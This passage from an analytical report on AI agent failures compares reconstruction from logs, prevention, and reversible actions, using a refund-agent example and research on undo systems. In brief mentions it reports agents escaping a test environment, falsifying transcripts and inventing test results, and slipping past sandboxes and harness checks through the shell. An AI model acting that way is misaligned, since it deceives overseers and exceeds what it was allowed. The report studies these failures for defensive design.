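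That assessment would have been hard to make without the power to demand evidence. METR had to negotiate for each dataset, whereas an official investigator in aviation would have had the right to demand the evidence. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US law on computer crime. Whatever the merits of a prosecution, a prosecutor or regulator could insist on seeing how the company had handled the June alert.

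On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had proposed a broader kind of inquiry. Outside investigators would also ask whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training and could be corrected. The July investigation covered none of these questions. OpenAI has published its own explanation of how the behavior arose and could be corrected, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Investigators would presumably need the training records and access to the model to do so.

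## How much to rely on reconstruction and how much on prevention

In August 2026, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company had searched more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the Hugging Face incident. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued the computing at $4 million to $15 million. That money could have paid for a lot of prevention. Most teams have far less to divide between preventing failures and being able to explain them.

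### The case for reconstruction

No test suite can list everything an open-ended agent might do wrong. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that a fixed set of tests can't cover a language model's behavior, partly because an outside provider may keep changing the model. Existing suites also leave large gaps. Kumar and colleagues found that InjecAgent's test cases covered only three of the 12 kinds of system in their registry.

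Much simpler software has the same problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The only way to learn that was to compare its predictions with what happened to real patients.

Unlike correcting one employee's mistake, a single diagnosis can protect many deployments, because every shop that uses the same lookup tool has the same missing unit. Findings can also prompt other developers to look for similar problems. Forlini reports that Anthropic did its own review after the Hugging Face breach and found three unrelated cases of similar behavior.

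Records also help settle who should pay. After the $8,420 refund, the shop might blame the lookup tool's vendor, the vendor might blame the model, and the model's provider might blame the shop's instructions. Without the context from step 9, the party with the least bargaining power will probably bear the loss. But records can incriminate the company that keeps them, so some companies will prefer not to keep them unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

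Near misses offer similar lessons with much less harm. If a spending cap blocks an $8,420 refund, the shop loses nothing and can still find out about the missing unit, then fix the tool before a smaller error gets under the cap.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly for a portfolio of defenses against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected part of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They discuss society's defenses against misuse, such as better software patching, and not agents' logs. But they also argue that restrictions on access to AI are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and this applies to a spending cap too. A shop that relies on a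 cap alone learns nothing about wrong refunds below the limit.

### The precedent of recovery-oriented computing

Computer scientists had a similar argument about servers 25 years ago. Patterson, Brown and colleagues, in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, complained that computers had become 10,000 times faster in two decades but still crashed so often that people became violent. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, described faults as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved." Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, pointed out that hardware breaks, programmers ship bugs and operators make mistakes, however careful everyone is. In a survey they cite, 65% of sites had suffered an outage visible to customers in the previous six months. They criticized engineers for trying to make failures rarer while neglecting repair time.

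Their case rests on the standard formula for availability, the share of time that a system works:

`availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)`

If a service runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails and then takes 10 hours to repair, it is available 99.0% of the time. Either doubling the average time before failure or halving the repair time raises that to 99.5%. Progress on repairs is easier to check. According to *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003), engineers can measure repair time directly, whereas a mean time to failure can be as long as 120 years.

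Brown and Patterson wanted recovery to be a "first-class" part of every system, much as Nian and colleagues now want auditability to be. Under their proposal, engineers would regularly test the recovery code on the live system, put operators through fire drills, and build tools to help find the root causes of failures. They would keep prevention and use recovery as a backstop for the failures it misses.

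This precedent supports recovery more than reconstruction. Operators can often restart a crashed server without knowing why it crashed, and doing so improves their result under the formula. The formula also counts only downtime, and the shop's refund service was never down. Restarting the refund agent would not have helped, because the lookup tool would still have returned a bare number. When a system keeps running but does the wrong thing, people can't finish the repair until they find the cause, and a good trace helps them find it faster.

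### The case against, with replies

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *POLAR* for checking an agent's actions beforehand because no later reasoning can repair an irreversible mistake. They are right. When harm is permanent, reconstructing the incident can't help the people already harmed and can only protect those who would have been harmed next.

The writer Derek Thompson has a similar worry. Kapoor and Narayanan read his essay as arguing that AI has dangers that surprise even its developers, and that these justify government limits on what companies may release. They reply that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only months, so such limits would gain little time. But they accept that testing models before deployment could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides disagree less about testing than about whether a government should be able to block a release.

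Records also don't prevent incidents if nobody acts on them, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that constantly monitoring agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring." Deployers can use the same records for prevention by feeding them to a monitor and giving someone the authority to act on its alerts.

Logging may encourage companies to launch too early, since a manager who hears that everything is on record may approve an agent that isn't ready. The worry is realistic, since Patil and colleagues propose that people check an agent's results after it acts instead of approving its actions beforehand. They argue that an undo feature and limits on damage make this safe enough, though they acknowledge that it won't suit every task. Supporters of reconstructability can answer that they would add a condition for launch without removing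 any, but a team with a deadline may still treat logging as a substitute for another condition. A sensible precaution is to judge the preventive controls first, as if no log existed.

Even a correct diagnosis may not produce a lasting fix. OpenAI closed one way out of its test environment, and agents soon used another. If the diagnosis is that the model ignored its instructions, a company that rents the model can't retrain it but can often change something else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's approvals in 105, with many reports in more than one group. The harness is ordinary software, so about three quarters of the reports involved a weakness that somebody could repair without a better model. In one common pattern, the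 harness stopped an agent from deleting a file with its built-in tool but let it delete the same file through the command shell.

Capable agents may also mislead investigators, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident showed. In 11% of the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. A separate recorder removes much of this risk, but an agent that suspects it is in a rerun might still behave differently. Greater capability also weakens prevention, because capable agents are better at getting around filters and out of sandboxes, so it doesn't clearly favor either approach.

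The last objection is that money is limited. For the shop, a refund cap might take an afternoon to build and storing traces costs about $12 a month, so the shop can easily afford both. Costs rise as a team adds more preventive controls and spends more hours on investigations. Traces also create a privacy risk that a cap does not. A team should generally start with the inexpensive parts of both approaches before paying for the expensive ones.

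### How many failures a diagnosis prevents

A simple model shows when reconstruction is worth paying for. Suppose that one cause, such as the missing unit, would strike *N* times if nobody fixed it, and that each strike gives investigators an independent chance *q* of finding a lasting fix. The first strike always happens. The second happens only if the first investigation fails, which has probability 1 − *q*. The third happens only if two investigations fail, which has probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. Adding these up gives:

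`expected strikes = (1 − (1 − q)^N) / q`

Suppose that poor records give *q* = 0.2 and good records give *q* = 0.6.

| Strikes if nobody fixes the cause | Expected strikes with poor records | Expected strikes with good records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Better records prevent nearly three more failures from a cause that would produce ten, but they can't reduce the risk of a catastrophe that can happen only once. The expected number of failures in that case is 1 however good the records are, whereas a control that stops 80% of such failures would cut it to 0.2.

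The model can also include such a control. If a share *s* of strikes gets past it and only those lead to an investigation, the expected number of strikes becomes (1 − (1 − *sq*)^*N*) / *q*. If the team investigates the blocked attempts as well, each of them offers another chance to find a fix, and the expected number is *s* times the original formula. For *N* = 10 and *s* = 0.2, the results are:

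| | Poor records | Good records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Control, with investigations only of failures that get through | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Control, with investigations of blocked attempts too | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If a team investigates only the failures that get past its controls, good controls make good records less useful, because there are fewer failures to investigate. The records are much more valuable if the team also investigates blocked attempts, which are near misses, because it can then learn from every attempt while only a few cause harm. This suggests that a team should keep full traces of the actions its controls block.

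Several of the model's assumptions flatter reconstruction:

- *Independent chances.* If one investigation fails because a record is missing, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Suppose that investigators always fix half of all causes at the first attempt and never fix the other half. The average chance is 0.5, for which the formula gives 2.0 expected strikes out of ten. The true average is 5.5.
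- *Immediate investigation.* A bad update could affect all of the shop's 10,000 daily refunds before anyone opened a trace.
- *Lasting fixes.* A new model or a new tool can bring back an old failure.
- *Records as the source of the fix.* Railway needed no trace to extend its deletion delay after PocketOS lost its data. Records deserve credit only for the difference between *q* with them and *q* without them.

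One simplification has the opposite effect. If a company shares its findings, *N* also includes the failures that other companies would have had. Nobody seems to have measured *q* for deployed agents, so 0.2 and 0.6 are only illustrations.

### Making actions reversible

A third option is to let the agent act but keep the action reversible for a while, as Railway now does with deleted volumes. GoEX, a system by Patil and colleagues, can undo database changes in two ways. It can hold a change open until a person commits it, which guarantees that a rollback will work but slows the system down. It can also ask a language model to write a reversing command and test that command on a small mock-up of the database, which lets other people keep working but doesn't guarantee that the rollback will work. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the damage by restricting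 the agent's credentials. The GoEX paper describes a design and gives no measured results.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what changed and go back. In 11 tasks where a routine command did hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and interrupted the user less than half as often, with negligible slowdown. Eleven tasks is a small test, but users clearly need a way to undo damage. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss.

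Only some of an agent's actions can be undone. *DeltaBox* (2026) can roll back an agent's sandbox in milliseconds, but it can't reverse a change to a remote database without help from the remote service. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until the whole task is ready to commit. The shop could hold refunds this way and pay them only after a final check. No system can take back a secret that an agent has read and passed on, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

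Designers also have to decide what to assume when they know of no way to undo an action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks for a compensating action for each tool call, such as a charge that cancels a refund. If it finds none, it treats the call as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because some calls, such as sending an email, have side effects but no compensating action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the safer assumption that an unfamiliar call is irreversible. They sorted 536 tools by how easily someone could reverse their effects, and labeled 115 of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the 536 with AI help, only 75 of the draft labels matched the reviewed ones.

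Their experiments also show that an undo can cause damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edit in every test, while merging the two versions preserved the edit when it was in a different paragraph. Whether an undo works can also depend on small differences in the environment. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of reversible actions in a task as something a designer can know from the tools before a run starts. These results make that look too optimistic, so a team should test each undo in its own deployment.

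An agent can also do harm while trying to recover from an error. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 12 simulated business workflows. It cut the connection just after a tool had acted, so the agent got no confirmation that the action had worked. The models completed 84% of the tasks under normal conditions, but when the connection failed, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, 53% of trials included a repeated action, such as charging a customer twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Keys eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose services supported them, but made no difference where the service ignored them. The shop should check that its payment service supports them.

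Refusing every action that lacks an undo can sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that does this with six models in three customer service settings. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting, mainly for weaker models handling airline bookings. It often lowered the scores of stronger models; in retail, for instance, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The score reflects completed tasks and does not directly measure prevented harm, so it may understate the gate's value.

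Undoing an agent's actions and reconstructing them require much of the same information. OpenDev, a coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves each file's earlier content in its operation log, which an investigator can also use to see what changed. But undoing an action can destroy evidence. When a user rejects an agent's changes in YoloFS, the system clears both the staged files and the journal of what the agent did, so an investigator should copy both before the user rejects the changes.

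An undo also has to remain available until somebody notices the mistake. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users became aware of the harm, 83% noticed at once, so a 48-hour delay would usually be long enough for damaged files. The shop's errors take a median of 10 days to surface. If the daily chance of discovery stays constant, only 13% of those errors would surface during a 48-hour hold on refunds.

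### A decision rule

Waghmare and Sufi suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each class of action:

| Class | What it takes to put the action right | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
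| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can put it right | Never act alone |

Reversibility is a good place to start, but recurrence and speed matter too. A team can ask four questions about each consequential action:

1. *Could one mistake cause harm that nobody can undo or afford?* If so, the team should not launch without a preventive control that the agent can't change. Good records do not make up for a missing control.
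2. *Can the team keep the action reversible for longer than people take to notice a mistake?* If so, it should do that before spending money on more elaborate controls.
3. *Could one cause do serious damage before anyone can investigate?* If so, the agent needs an automatic limit on how much it can do in an hour or a day.
4. *Would the same cause strike again?* If so, the team should not launch without records of the model's inputs and the agent's authority. Replay and causal tests are worth adding where failures are frequent or costly.

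A deployment may need several measures at once, but an agent whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as one that drafts replies for a person to send, needs little more than a log of its actions.

### Three agents

| | Refund agent | Database administrator agent | Agent controlling a heated chemical tank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Partly, if the customer returns the money | Usually, with backups, but not if data leaks | Not if someone is hurt |
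| Would the cause strike again? | Yes, perhaps dozens of times a year | Probably, including at other companies | Rarely at one plant, more often across many |
| How fast is the harm? | Seconds for one refund, months for a large total | Seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Main reliance | A cap and good records | Reversible actions | Prevention |

The refund agent needs prevention and reconstruction about equally. The shop has about 36 serious failures a year. Suppose they all have the same cause and each would overpay by $8,336, as the coat refund did. Without controls, they would cost about $300,000 a year. A $500 cap would limit the loss to $18,000. Good records without a cap, at *q* = 0.6, would cut the 36 failures to 1.7 and the loss to about $14,000. Using both would bring the loss below $1,000. In practice the loss would be higher, because the shop can take a month to notice a failure and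 about three happen in that time. The shop should also limit total refunds per hour in case a bad update affects every run.

For the database administrator agent, the first priority is reversibility. The agent can delete years of work in seconds, but a deletion delay and backups under a separate account can make most of that damage temporary. The team has to set these up in advance. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, one database tool made its changes permanent before it returned a result, so a later rollback command did nothing. They could reverse the change only because they had saved the earlier values. If colleagues keep working after the mistake, the team also needs a detailed record of what the agent changed, because restoring the whole database would erase that later work. Backups can't undo a data leak, so the agent should not be able to read sensitive tables or send data outside the company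 without approval.

The agent that controls the tank needs prevention above all, because overheating could kill someone the first time it happens. A hardware cutoff should turn off the heater at a set temperature, whatever the agent or its harness does. Waghmare and Sufi require approval for every change to the physical world, but nobody can sensibly approve hundreds of small adjustments an hour. An operator could instead approve a safe range for the agent to work within.

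The tank still needs a recorder that stores both sensor readings and the agent's context. Whenever the cutoff trips, the plant should investigate as seriously as if the tank had burst. In the model's example of a cause with ten chances to produce a failure, investigating blocked attempts reduced the expected number of failures from 1.2 to 0.3. If a tank does burst, the records may help protect other plants that run the same agent, but that benefit would not justify starting up the first plant without a cutoff.
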